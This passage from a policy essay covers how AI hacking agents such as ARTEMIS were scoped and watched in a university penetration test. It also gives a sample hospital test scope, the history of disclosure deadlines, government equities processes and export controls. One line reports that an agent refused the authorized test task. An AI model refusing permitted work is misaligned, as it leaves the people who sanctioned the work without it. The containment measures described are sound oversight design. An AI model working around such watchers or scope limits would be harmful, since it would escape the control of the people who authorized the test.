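Lin and colleagues tested ARTEMIS and other agents on a university network, and avoided most third-party problems by excluding third parties from the test. The university owned the target, and its disclosure policy gave standing permission to test it. The scope covered twelve subnets (blocks of network addresses), seven open to the public and five reachable only through the university's private connection. Everything else was out of scope, including the university's other networks, outside vendors and cloud providers.

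Computer science students trained by the IT department watched the agents. They could stop a run by killing the agent's process, shutting down the machine it ran on or cutting that machine's network connection. Each method would work even if the others failed or the agent ignored instructions. The students were to step in if an agent left the scope or did anything that could lock accounts, corrupt data permanently, interrupt a service or deceive staff. IT staff knew about the test and manually approved flagged actions that the university's defences would otherwise have stopped. The university fixed every flaw before the study came out.

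Under their instructions, the humans could do nearly anything short of destructive actions, using their best judgement. They could restart a machine if an exploit required it. If an action seemed more likely to do harm than good, they were to pause and ask their university contact.

The agents' prompt was stricter and more literal. It listed the subnets and prohibited testing any other address. The agents could use the supplied password only on those subnets, had to keep all files on one machine and could not send data through public web services. But the prompt did not name a contact or tell the agents to pause and ask. It also allowed high-volume techniques "within reason", which left much to their judgement. That was probably acceptable because a person was watching every step.

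Two of the other agents in the study, Incalmo and MAPTA, could accept only a list of targets, so they never received the other restrictions. This had no consequences because one stalled early and the other refused the task. ARTEMIS posed a less obvious problem because it handed work to sub-agents, and a separate module wrote their instructions for each task. Lin and colleagues call this step critical to keeping the system in bounds. If the module had left out a limit, the sub-agent would not have received it.

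### A one-page scope for an agent

The table below gives a scope for the hospital test, which runs on a rented cloud server. The addresses come from a range reserved for examples. Limits marked "Tell" go into the instructions of the agent and every sub-agent. "Enforce" means that people or equipment outside the agent impose the limit.

| Term | What a human would take as implied | What the agent needs |
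|---|---|---|
| Targets: 192.0.2.10 to 192.0.2.14, the appointment system | Strangers' computers are off limits | Enforce: a firewall blocks all other addresses. Tell: the internet is not a target |
| Exclusions: ward equipment at 192.0.2.20, the laboratory, the cloud host's own services | A link to the laboratory is not an invitation | Enforce: the hospital blocks routes from the appointment system to all three |
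| Methods: prove a flaw, then stop; no flooding, deletion, account lockouts or deceiving staff | Proof means enough to convince the client | Tell: reading the planted record is proof. Enforce: a cap on traffic |
| Passwords: the test account only | Report a password you find; don't try it | Tell: the same rule, in those words |
| Hours: Saturday 08:00 to Sunday 20:00 | Background jobs stop too | Enforce: the account expires and the connection closes |
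| Data: keep on the test machine, delete within 30 days | Don't paste patient records into a website | Enforce: no uploads. Tell: open no real records |
| Contacts: a named duty manager at the hospital and one at the contractor | If in doubt, ring | Tell: which doubts require a pause. Enforce: a person approves any restart of a service |
| Stop if a service slows, a real record opens, another owner's name appears or a real intruder turns up | Anyone sensible would stop | Tell: the same list. Enforce: a watcher with three separate ways to end the run; only the hospital can restart it |
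| New flaws in other people's software | Tell the client and keep quiet | Tell: record the flaw and contact nobody. A named person reports it |
| Signed by the hospital's chief executive and the contractor's test lead, with the cloud host's rules attached | The signer had the power to sign | Nothing; the contractor checks this before the run |

A firewall around the agent's machine would not be enough to protect the laboratory. Once the agent is inside the appointment system, it can try to reach other systems from there, and that traffic never passes through the contractor's firewall. The hospital has to block the route at its end. Some limits are also hard to enforce with equipment. Equipment can block a connection to the laboratory, but it can't easily distinguish between a patient's record the agent opened because the proof required it and one it opened because it was next on the list.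 For those limits, the contractor has to rely on clear instructions and a person watching. Given the 2026 intrusions, relying on instructions for anything that equipment can enforce would be rash.

The hospital can authorize everything on this page except part of the line about new flaws. It can decide who reports a flaw in the open-source program, but it cannot decide for the program's other users how long they should wait to hear about it.

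## Disclosure deadlines up to 2025

By 2025, finders usually handled flaws like the one in the two volunteers' open-source program through coordinated disclosure, with a deadline of about 90 days. Finders and vendors reached that compromise after years of argument.

### Silence, full disclosure and 45 days

Finders once told the vendor about a flaw and waited for a patch, however long it took. Some vendors took so long that in the 1990s frustrated finders turned to "full disclosure", releasing the details to everyone at the same time on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq (Ozment, 2005).

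Supporters of private reporting and of full disclosure both claimed to protect users, and Google's *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (2010) sets out their arguments. Private reporting gives the vendor a chance to repair the flaw before attackers learn of it. The case for full disclosure is that attackers may already know, in which case publication lets users defend themselves and puts pressure on the vendor. But many users can't defend themselves. A hospital that learns of a flaw in its booking software may be unable to fix it or to run its clinics without the software.

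CERT/CC is a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports of security flaws from finders to vendors. *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Hernan, 2000) announced that from 9 October 2000 the centre would publish flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. The centre could publish sooner if attackers were already using a flaw, and later if the repair meant changing an established standard.

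Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Government Technology that "the bad guys don't need 45 days", though he conceded that CERT/CC could hardly satisfy both camps. CERT/CC argues in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* that 45 days is already tough for a large organisation, and that without a responsible outlet, finders often feel they have to go public to force a repair. The deadline was therefore partly a way to persuade finders to keep quiet for six weeks, since they knew that disclosure would follow.

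### From finding to publishing

If the contractor in the hospital example follows the usual process, it goes like this:

1. The contractor validates the flaw by reproducing it on its own copy of the program and working out which versions are affected.
2. It looks for the right contact, usually a security address or a private reporting form. If nobody answers, it can publish after giving notice or ask CERT/CC to try, according to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*.
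3. It sends a technical description and states its deadline. It should use a secure channel, because an attacker would find the report as useful as the volunteers do.
4. The two sides try to agree on how severe the flaw is, which affects how urgently the volunteers treat it.
5. The volunteers write and test a fix. The contractor can suggest one, and should check the result, because first patches are sometimes incomplete or create a new flaw.
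6. The volunteers, or another body entitled to do so, assign a CVE identifier. This is a number in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, and it lets everyone be sure they are discussing the same flaw.
7. The volunteers release the fix with an advisory telling users what to install. The contractor publishes its own account then or later.

Two international standards describe how vendors should handle vulnerabilities. ISO/IEC 29147 covers how a vendor receives reports from outsiders and publishes advisories. ISO/IEC 30111 covers the work inside the company, from checking a report to releasing the fix. Both are voluntary unless a law or contract adopts them, and neither sets a deadline for the fix.

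The process gets harder when many vendors share a flaw, for instance because their products include the same library. The first vendor to release a fix may reveal the flaw to attackers, who could use it against the other vendors' customers. A coordinator such as CERT/CC forwards the report to the affected vendors and negotiates the publication date with them. CERT/CC may also brief trusted parties who can help, including vendors whose products are unaffected and operators of critical infrastructure it believes are at risk. It prefers vendors to assign their own CVE identifiers, but steps in when they can't agree on who should do it. If a vendor disputes CERT/CC's assessment, CERT/CC also publishes the vendor's statement.

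A finder cannot count on CERT/CC's help, because it sometimes declines valid reports that are minor or that it has no time for. Coordination also increases the risk of a leak, since more companies know about the flaw. Project Zero, Google's team of flaw-hunters, refuses by default to share reports with affected third parties because it has seen such arrangements lead to slower patches and a greater risk of leaks (Google Project Zero, 2019). Large cases have still forced it to wait, as when Google withheld details of Spectre and Meltdown, design flaws in processors from several makers, for 216 days.

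### Project Zero's 90 days

Google set up Project Zero in July 2014. *Announcing Project Zero* (Evans, 2014) described a well-staffed team that would replace part-time research. For over a decade, Google's researchers had let vendors choose the publication date. Many fixes took more than six months and some never came. In 2010, Google had complained that vendors were using "responsible disclosure" to delay fixes, sometimes for years, and had proposed 60 days as a reasonable limit for fixing critical flaws in widely used software.

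Google's Project Zero gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, or seven if attackers were already using it. Google (2015) called 90 days a middle-of-the-road figure, between CERT/CC's 45 and the 120 allowed by ZDI, another programme that reports flaws to vendors. Project Zero enforced this limit on one Microsoft flaw even though the company was two days from releasing a patch, according to Threatpost's *Google Adds Grace Period to Disclosure Policy*. In February 2015, Google added a 14-day grace period for vendors with a patch scheduled.

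Until 2020, the team could publish as soon as a vendor released a fix, so fixing a bug quickly gave the vendor's users no extra time to install the fix. Willis (2020) announced a trial in which the team would publish on day 90, even if the fix came earlier. He also hoped vendors would use the time to repair the underlying cause, because too many had been "papering over the cracks" and leaving attackers a slightly different way in.

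The trial did not noticeably speed up patches, and vendors still worried about publication before most users had updated. Willis (2021) therefore separated the time for fixing from the time for installing in a rule called "90+30". Vendors had 90 days to produce a fix, and if they met that deadline, users had 30 more to install it before the team published the details. The table shows when the details would come out under each rule.

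| Rule | Fixed on day 20 | Fixed on day 100, with a grace period | Unfixed, no grace period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | As early as day 20 | Some time after the fix | From day 90 |
| 2020 trial | Day 90 | Day 100 | Day 90 |
| 2021, "90+30" | Day 50 | Day 120 | Day 90 |

Willis expected to shorten the periods to 84 and 28 days in 2022, but "90+30" lasted until November 2026, when *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) replaced it with a stricter schedule.

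The 2025 change addressed a different delay, which Willis (2025) calls the "upstream patch gap". When a chipmaker fixes a driver, phone owners are no safer until phone makers include the fix in their own updates. Project Zero began announcing, within about a week of each report, which vendor had received it, which product it concerned and when the deadline would expire. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists, for example, a flaw in Apple's Image Frameworks, reported on 30 October 2026 with a deadline of 28 January 2027. Phone makers and other downstream companies can watch the list and ask their suppliers what fixes are coming, without Project Zero having to share the report itself.

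Willis maintains that the notice does not help attackers because it contains no technical details. That argument is convincing for a product as large as an operating system, but less so for a small library, where an attacker who knows only the name knows roughly where to look.

Some critics object to Google running such a scheme at all. In a comment on security researcher Bruce Schneier's blog post *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), Ian McKellar argued that Google benefits when its team reduces confidence in competitors' products. He added that half the flaws then listed were in Google's own products, and that holding Google to the same standard was critical to the team's credibility.

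### A norm backed by a threat

In most countries, a private person who finds a flaw has no general legal duty to report it. A contract can create one, as when a client pays a tester to report everything, and some statutes require particular companies to report flaws to the state. Otherwise, a disclosure deadline is only a norm, as are the disclosure policies that AI developers have since adopted. Project Zero can only press Microsoft to fix a flaw by threatening to publish it, which works if vendors believe the threat.

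Disclosure deadlines seem to get vendors to fix flaws. Between February 2015, when the grace period began, and July 2025, Google Project Zero counted 1,927 reports under its 90-day deadline. Vendors fixed 1,629 of these flaws within 90 days and another 238 in the grace period. The team published the remaining 60 without a patch. This is a large improvement over the decade in which vendors set the disclosure date.

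It is harder to say how much of this the deadline caused. The earliest figures overstate how well the policy worked. In February 2015 Google reported that 95% of a recent group of 73 flaws had met the 90-day limit, but it counted only flaws that had been both filed and fixed since 1 October. A flaw filed in December could be counted only if the vendor had fixed it quickly.

Schoen (2022) has better data, which show that the average time to a fix fell from 67 days for flaws reported in 2019 to 54 in 2020 and 52 in 2021. In 2021 vendors missed the deadline and grace period only once. But much of the fall came from a catch-all group of more than forty smaller or less frequently tested vendors, whose average dropped from 63 days to 29. If that group's average had stayed at 63 days, with the same mix of reports as in 2019, the overall average for 2021 would have been about 62. Schoen acknowledges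 that the group's improvement may reflect a change in what the team chose to test.

He also warns that vendors may handle Project Zero's reports faster than other people's, because the team is trusted and will publish. According to the team's policy page, some vendors have put its reports ahead of those without a deadline. Some of the speed may therefore have come from delaying work on flaws that other people reported, which could be just as dangerous.

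### Exposed users and rival finders

The main argument against deadlines is that users suffer for the vendor's delay. Virus Bulletin's *Google relaxes disclosure policy following criticism* (2015) reports the complaint that patching can be complicated when a flaw lies deep in the code. One reader of Google's 2010 proposal pointed out that some critical infrastructure needs recertification after any change, so even a finished patch may take a long time to reach it.

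Project Zero replies that publishing a few unfixed flaws makes little difference to attackers in the short term, because a typical report covers only one of the several flaws an attacker would need and the patch usually follows soon after a missed deadline. This argument depends on the patch being close. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study of a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits, found that developers took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit and finished almost a third within a week. If a vendor is a month late, skilled attackers could therefore have a working exploit before the patch is released.

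Publishing the fix can expose users as well, particularly in open-source software, where anyone can read the changed code. Schoen found that developers of WebKit, the engine behind Apple's Safari browser, published their fixes after 12 days on average but took another 61 days to ship them. In the meantime, a capable attacker could study the fix while users were still vulnerable.

Supporters of deadlines answer that attackers may find the flaw anyway. If this almost never happened, a flaw known only to its finder and the vendor could be left unfixed with little risk. Ablon and Bogart found that outsiders had discovered and disclosed a median of 0.87% of the flaws in the collection over 90 days, and 5.76% over a year. When they treated the 14 years as a single period, the figure was 40%.

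*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) reported much higher figures, based on 2,679 serious flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. It counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two separate parties had reported it, and found an overall rate of 12.7%. Within three months of the first report, a second party had reported 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of those in Android.

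The two studies measured different things. Ablon and Bogart compared a private stock of flaws, chosen for use in attacks, with those that became public. The journalist Hanno Böck objects that this comparison cannot show how many of the flaws other secret collectors had also found, so the true overlap could be higher. Herr and colleagues studied reports to the same vendor, and could usually count a second report only if it arrived before the patch. Their records also miss some duplicate discoveries. Two teams found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL credited only one. On the other hand, Herr and colleagues counted Google's own automated testing as a separate finder when an outsider reported the same Chrome flaw.

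The figures from Herr and colleagues are probably the better guide for deciding how long to give a browser maker to fix a flaw, because they come from the same kind of software and the same kind of finder. But they measure how often a second person reports a flaw, and that person is not an attacker. The most direct evidence about attackers comes from Willis, who wrote in 2020 that Project Zero regularly found flaws that attackers had already exploited, but he gave no rate.

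A low rediscovery rate would not by itself justify longer disclosure deadlines. It could mean that software contains so many flaws that two searchers rarely find the same one, in which case fixing one leaves an attacker with plenty of others. Rescorla (2005) had already questioned, in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, whether looking for flaws was worthwhile at all.

Even Android's 20% supports hurrying the vendor more than it supports publishing an unfixed flaw. Publishing reveals the flaw to every attacker who reads the report, when before there was only some chance that an attacker knew about it. The product's users may well be worse off, so the justification has to be that other vendors will see what happened and fix their own flaws in time.

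## Government decisions to disclose or keep zero-days

Disclosure deadlines are meant for finders who want a flaw fixed. Intelligence agencies, militaries and police sometimes want it left unfixed, because a flaw nobody else knows about can get them into a target's phone or network. But leaving it unfixed also exposes hospitals and ministries in their own country. The United States and Britain each have a procedure for deciding whether to tell the vendor, and officials call the competing interests "equities". Government bodies that test AI models can now find such flaws too.

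### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The US government set up its Vulnerabilities Equities Process in 2010 and kept it secret until 2014. That year, Bloomberg reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign communications and protects American ones, had been exploiting the Heartbleed vulnerability for at least two years. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence denied this and revealed the process to support its denial. According to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, agencies had not followed the process for its first three years. Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, told the newsletter that only the NSA was reviewing the vulnerabilities it held, using its own internal procedure.

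*Commercial and Government Information Technology and Industrial Control Product or System Vulnerabilities* (2015) is the U.S. government's 2010 policy, released in redacted form because of a lawsuit. It covered flaws that were new and not publicly known, whether government staff or contractors discovered them or companies or foreign allies disclosed them to the government. A 2017 charter replaced the policy and put the National Security Council in charge. The charter favours disclosure unless the government has a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

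The review board includes the NSA, the CIA, the military's Cyber Command, and the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Energy and State. The steps are:

1. The agency that found the flaw describes it to the process's secretariat and recommends disclosing or withholding it.
2. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day. They have five days to explain how either choice would affect their work.
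3. If the agencies can't agree, the board votes.
4. If the board chooses disclosure, the agency that found the flaw has seven business days to carry it out. If the board chooses to withhold, it reconsiders every year.

If the government learns that criminals or another state are using a withheld flaw, board members have one business day to decide whether to release it. The board can also tell only selected organisations about a flaw, limit how agencies use it, or inform the vendor by unspecified "indirect means". Unlike Project Zero, the board has no final date by which it must disclose a flaw, and it can renew a decision to withhold every year until someone else exposes or fixes the flaw.

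The board weighs a flaw's usefulness to agencies against the danger to the public and to critical infrastructure. Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, doubts that the board can measure that danger. She told Zero Day that even Microsoft struggles to, because other companies build Microsoft's code into medical devices and banking machines without telling it.

Agencies can skip the board's review for a flaw they bought under a non-disclosure agreement or received from a foreign government under a similar understanding, although they must report it to the board's chair. A seller needs such an agreement to sell the same flaw to other customers. The exception therefore covers flaws that several buyers may already hold, which are among the most dangerous to leave unfixed.

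The 2010 policy also exempted flaws found in "federally-sponsored open and unclassified research", whether at an agency, a national laboratory or a company working for the government. Researchers could report these flaws straight to the vendor, but they still had to notify the secretariat, which was part of the NSA. The secretariat then informed the other agencies, so agencies that might exploit the flaw would also learn of it.

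### The published counts

Congress requires annual figures, but the first public ones, released at the end of the Biden administration, covered a single year. The government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, including 29 that were new to the process and ten that it had kept secret in earlier years, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. The office does not know how many of the 39 the vendors fixed, because the intelligence agencies don't collect that information.

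The number of flaws kept is still secret. Officials had earlier claimed to disclose more than 90% of the flaws they reviewed. If that rate held for new flaws in 2023, the board kept at most about three of them. But it also disclosed ten previously kept flaws that year, more than three years' worth at that pace. Either those flaws had built up over several years, or the board had been keeping more than the percentage suggests. Neither figure includes flaws that skipped the review.

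The reporting duty is the only part of the process that Congress has written into law. An administration can change the rest if it notifies the intelligence committees.

### The British process

The UK's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, published the outline of a British Equities Process in November 2018 with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that helps the public and businesses defend themselves (GCHQ and NCSC, 2018).

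| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A board drawn from intelligence, military, law enforcement and civilian departments | Panels centred on GCHQ, with the NCSC's chief executive as last reviewer |
| Reason needed to keep a flaw | A demonstrable, overriding interest in using it | A clear and overriding national security benefit |
| Review of a kept flaw | Every year | Within twelve months |
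| Outside check | Reports to the congressional intelligence committees | The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), a surveillance watchdog |

In Britain, the head of a defensive body makes the final decision, and a watchdog examines how the process works in practice. The British members are drawn from a narrower group than those of the American board. In *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord welcomed the publication but complained that the people deciding came almost entirely from the intelligence community, and asked for members from industry and civil society. The American board also has no members from industry or civil society.

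The NCSC considers it "naïve" to disclose everything. In remarks quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*, it argued that if it were separate from GCHQ, the other agencies would keep looking for flaws and the NCSC would lose its say over them. That is a good argument for including defenders in disclosure decisions, but it doesn't show how often their view prevails.

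### When a government AI tester finds one

CAISI, the American testing centre, is part of NIST, which belongs to the Commerce Department. The 2010 policy applied to every component of the government and its contractors, so a flaw found by CAISI or a company it hired would be a government discovery. The research exemption would determine whether the board had to review it. CAISI's evaluations are unclassified, but a test that uses an unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement is hard to call "open".

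If the current rules keep the exemption, CAISI could tell the vendor about an exempt flaw immediately. Under the 2010 policy, agencies had to withhold any other flaw from outsiders until the review was over.

A developer's contract could further complicate disclosure. Executive Order 14409, discussed below, provides for "nondisclosure requirements" on the government's access to new models, presumably to protect the developer's secrets. If a requirement also covered the model's output, an agency might argue that a flaw the model found fell under the exception for non-disclosure agreements. Outsiders have little information about this because, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing.

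Dunton (2026) notes in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that AISI, the British tester, belongs to the science department. It is not part of GCHQ. The British process deals with flaws "known to GCHQ", though IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019* acknowledges that analysts "elsewhere within government" may find them. On that definition, a flaw AISI found would fall outside the process until GCHQ learned of it, which could happen as soon as AISI asked the NCSC for help in reaching a vendor.

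The AI Security Institute (AISI) does not appear to have published a rule on whether to disclose software zero-days. *From bugs to bypasses*, which it wrote with the NCSC, concerns the disclosure of flaws in AI safeguards. A vendor whose product AISI tests therefore cannot tell whether it will be the first to hear about a flaw.

### Gold Eagle

American developers that use their own models to find flaws can send them to a newer body, the "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", which the White House launched on 14 July 2026 under the name Gold Eagle. President Trump had ordered its creation on 2 June in Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order told the Treasury Secretary to form the clearinghouse in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure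 Security Agency (CISA), the civilian cyber-defence agency. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate scanning for flaws, confirm those found and help distribute patches.

At Gold Eagle's launch, the administration had not publicly settled which agency would run it day to day, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). In August, CISA and the Treasury followed with a tool that spots duplicate reports and supports validation (Jamison, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, 2026). According to the law firm Steptoe, anyone can submit a flaw, anonymously if they wish, through an online platform at Carnegie Mellon University, which houses CERT/CC. Gold Eagle then sorts the reports, and the flaws and suggested fixes later appear publicly on the platform.

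Taking part is voluntary, whereas China makes companies report flaws to the state. Gold Eagle also cannot order a vendor to repair anything. The same executive order invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, and it rules out using that scheme to create compulsory licensing. (Another part tells prosecutors to give priority to AI-enabled hacking.)

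It is less clear who receives the findings. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) notes that the announcement did not say which companies would take part, how long findings would stay within the group, or whether a vendor in the group could warn its own customers. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, criticizes the order for setting up a way for AI companies to notify the government early but no procedure for getting their models' findings to the people who defend systems. Security experts interviewed in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government's promises were overblown, though they expected some help with deciding which patches to install first.

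A flaw submitted to the clearinghouse can reach agencies that also carry out cyberattacks. The NSA helped shape the clearinghouse, and the order doesn't limit what an agency may do with a flaw it learns about there. Under the 2010 equities policy, a company's disclosure to the government was itself a reason to start a review involving the NSA and the CIA. None of this means that an agency has exploited a submission. But a developer that wants the flaw fixed would be wise to tell the vendor at the same time and set an ordinary deadline, because an agency gains little by keeping a flaw secret when the vendor is already repairing it.

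### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. The joint notice found no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" in a separate notice, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The mixed messages unsettled markets. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the companies and the administration then coordinated their statements.

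Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying algorithms they did not name. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to survive attack by quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

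The companies had no single vendor to tell, because fixing the problem means replacing the affected mathematics wherever anyone uses it. Even CERT/CC's 45-day rule allowed more time when a repair meant changing an established standard, so withholding the method for a while is easy to defend. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had publicly described two earlier attacks that July, but neither affected a system in use.

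Telling one government first is harder to defend. People all over the world rely on this cryptography, and the companies mentioned no recipient outside the US government. The NSA has an interest in reading foreign messages that use it. Under the 2010 equities policy, anyone in government who found a flaw in an NSA-approved cryptographic function had to report it to the NSA, which would then take responsibility for it. The companies did not mention an equities review, so the public cannot tell from their statement whether anyone argued for interests other than the NSA's.

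The public did get the remedy, which is to switch to the new standards. Disclosing only the remedy is closer to the equities board's middle options than to full disclosure or silence. It protects those who can switch quickly, but an administrator who doesn't know which algorithm is weak can't decide which systems to move first. If the weaknesses let someone read encrypted messages, switching will not protect messages that an agency has already recorded, so the secret could stay useful to intelligence agencies well after the migration is over.

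### Keeping a flaw that AI could find again

The argument for keeping some flaws is that agencies can use them. IPCO's *The Equities Process* gives preventing terrorist attacks and identifying people who sexually exploit children as examples of such use. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) quotes Rob Joyce, who ran the American process that year, as wanting to keep some for use against "extremely capable actors". Disclosing a flaw protects everyone who uses the product, including those targets.

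Supporters of disclosure by default reply that the benefit goes to a few agencies while every user of the product carries the risk, and that agencies can't be sure of keeping a secret. A group called the Shadow Brokers released EternalBlue, an NSA exploit, which SecurityWeek treats as proof that the agency builds attack tools from the flaws it keeps. Attackers then used EternalBlue in the 2017 WannaCry outbreak, which disrupted British hospitals.

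Whether a government should disclose a zero-day or keep it depends heavily on how soon someone else will find the same flaw, as with disclosure deadlines. Ablon and Bogart found low rediscovery rates, which favour keeping it. The exploits they studied remained useful for an average of 6.9 years, a figure that Wired-Gov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* contrasts with the speed of AI discovery.

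Those numbers come from a time when skilled people did the searching. If AI made rediscovery ten times as fast, Ablon and Bogart's yearly rate of 5.76% would rise to about 45%. By the board's next annual review, others would have found nearly half the flaws it had kept secret. The tenfold increase is hypothetical, and nobody seems to have measured the real one, but Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. The December findings are also suggestive, but the companies said only that they had found weaknesses separately, which could mean different ones.

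AI also makes a disclosed flaw cheaper to replace. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 tells the national security agencies to work with industry to put the most advanced models in their staff's hands. An agency with such a model gives up less by disclosing a flaw, because it can look for another. The same models could also swamp the equities board, whose published output is a few dozen disclosures a year. Healey and Daniel (2026), in *After the Flood*, argue that the coming flood of flaws demands changes to the process. (Daniel is the former Obama adviser.)

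For ordinary software, all this favours disclosure, and a yearly review looks far too slow for any flaw the board still keeps. A fixed expiry date, after which the agency must disclose unless the board votes again, would put the burden of justifying secrecy on whoever wants it. Weaknesses in widely used cryptography are different because no vendor can patch them in 90 days. Faster rediscovery makes it more urgent to replace the cryptography, but publishing the method before people have replaced it would give it to attackers who haven't found it yet.

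## Export controls on intrusion software

A developer that reports a flaw often has to send the details to a vendor or maintainer in another country, and export law restricts some of what it can send. The restrictions come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty governments that agree on lists of weapons and "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The lists have legal force only through each government's own laws, and each government decides which exports to license.

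### What the 2013 controls cover

In 2013 the governments in the Wassenaar Arrangement added hacking tools to the dual-use list. They defined "intrusion software" as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protective measures. The software must also extract or change data, or alter a program's normal execution path so that it runs external instructions. Many working exploits fit this definition.

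The controls cover systems, equipment and software for generating, commanding or delivering intrusion software, along with some "technology", but not intrusion software itself. In export law, "technology" means technical information. If a company sells a console for planting spyware on phones and directing it, the controls cover the console but not the spyware. A bank that finds the spyware can send a copy to a security firm abroad without violating the controls.

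The entry for technology used to develop intrusion software alarmed researchers, because someone who explains to a foreign vendor how an exploit works is arguably passing on such technology. When the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a draft rule in May 2015, it received almost 300 comments. The Bureau's *Information Security Controls* (2021) sorts the objections into three groups. Many commenters said that the entries covered far more than the drafters intended, that licensing would burden legitimate work, or that the technology entry "could cripple legitimate cybersecurity research".

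The United States dropped the draft and went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate. The December 2017 amendments narrowed the hardware and software controls to tools for "command and control" and excluded products that only deliver ordinary software updates. They also exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response".

Both exemptions require that the recipient be responsible for carrying out or coordinating the repair, and that the information be shared to fix the flaw or deal with the incident. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) lists product developers, system administrators, emergency response teams and bug bounty organisers as examples of such recipients. (EAR stands for the Export Administration Regulations, the main American rules on dual-use exports.) Two researchers who swap exploit-building notes out of general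 interest do not qualify, though their work may fall under a separate exclusion for research they intend to publish.

### The American rule

The bureau put the amended controls into American law in October 2021. They took effect in March 2022, and the bureau revised them that May. The main entries are:

| Control number | What it covers | Possible example from an AI test |
|---|---|---|
| 4A005 | Systems and equipment specially designed or modified to generate, command and control, or deliver intrusion software | A machine built to launch exploits |
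| 4D004 | Software for the same purposes | An agent's toolkit for launching exploits |
| 4E001.a | Technology for developing, producing or using those items | The toolkit's design notes |
| 4E001.c | Technology for developing intrusion software | An explanation of how to build an exploit |

(Another entry, 4D001.a, covers software for developing or producing the items under 4A005 and 4D004.)

Exporters need a licence to send these items anywhere except Canada unless an exception applies, according to Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*. The most important one is License Exception ACE, short for Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which opens most of the world. eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* reproduces the regulation as it stood in August 2026. An exporter cannot use ACE in these cases:

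- The item is going to a country under the strictest American restrictions, such as Cuba or Iran.
- The recipient is a government body of a country in Group D, a broad list that includes China. There are narrow allowances for police, courts and national incident response teams in Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan.
- The recipient is a private person or company in a Group D country that the US lists for national security reasons or under an arms embargo, which again includes China. ACE still covers American subsidiaries, banks, insurers and medical institutions there, and anyone receiving the item for vulnerability disclosure or incident response.
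- The exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item on a system without its owner's authorization.

The last restriction makes the owner's permission matter in export law as well as in the hacking statutes.

"Government" here includes state-run research institutions and anyone acting on a government's behalf. One company objected that it would have to check a researcher's government ties before talking to them. In the final rule, published in the Federal Register (2022), the bureau accepted that exporters would sometimes have to do this, but kept the requirement because a government could otherwise obtain the tools through a consultant.

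Many commercial testing tools fall under older encryption controls instead, because they encrypt their traffic or crack passwords. Those controls have their own licence exception. In 2022 the bureau extended the bar on unauthorized use to that exception, because an exporter could otherwise have avoided the bar by adding encryption to a hacking tool.

The regulations do not cover published software and technology. A developer needs a licence to send an unpublished toolkit to a Chinese ministry, but not to post it for anyone to download. This exclusion protects open research, and restricting what everyone already has would achieve little. It also means the controls do nothing to discourage developers from publishing something dangerous.

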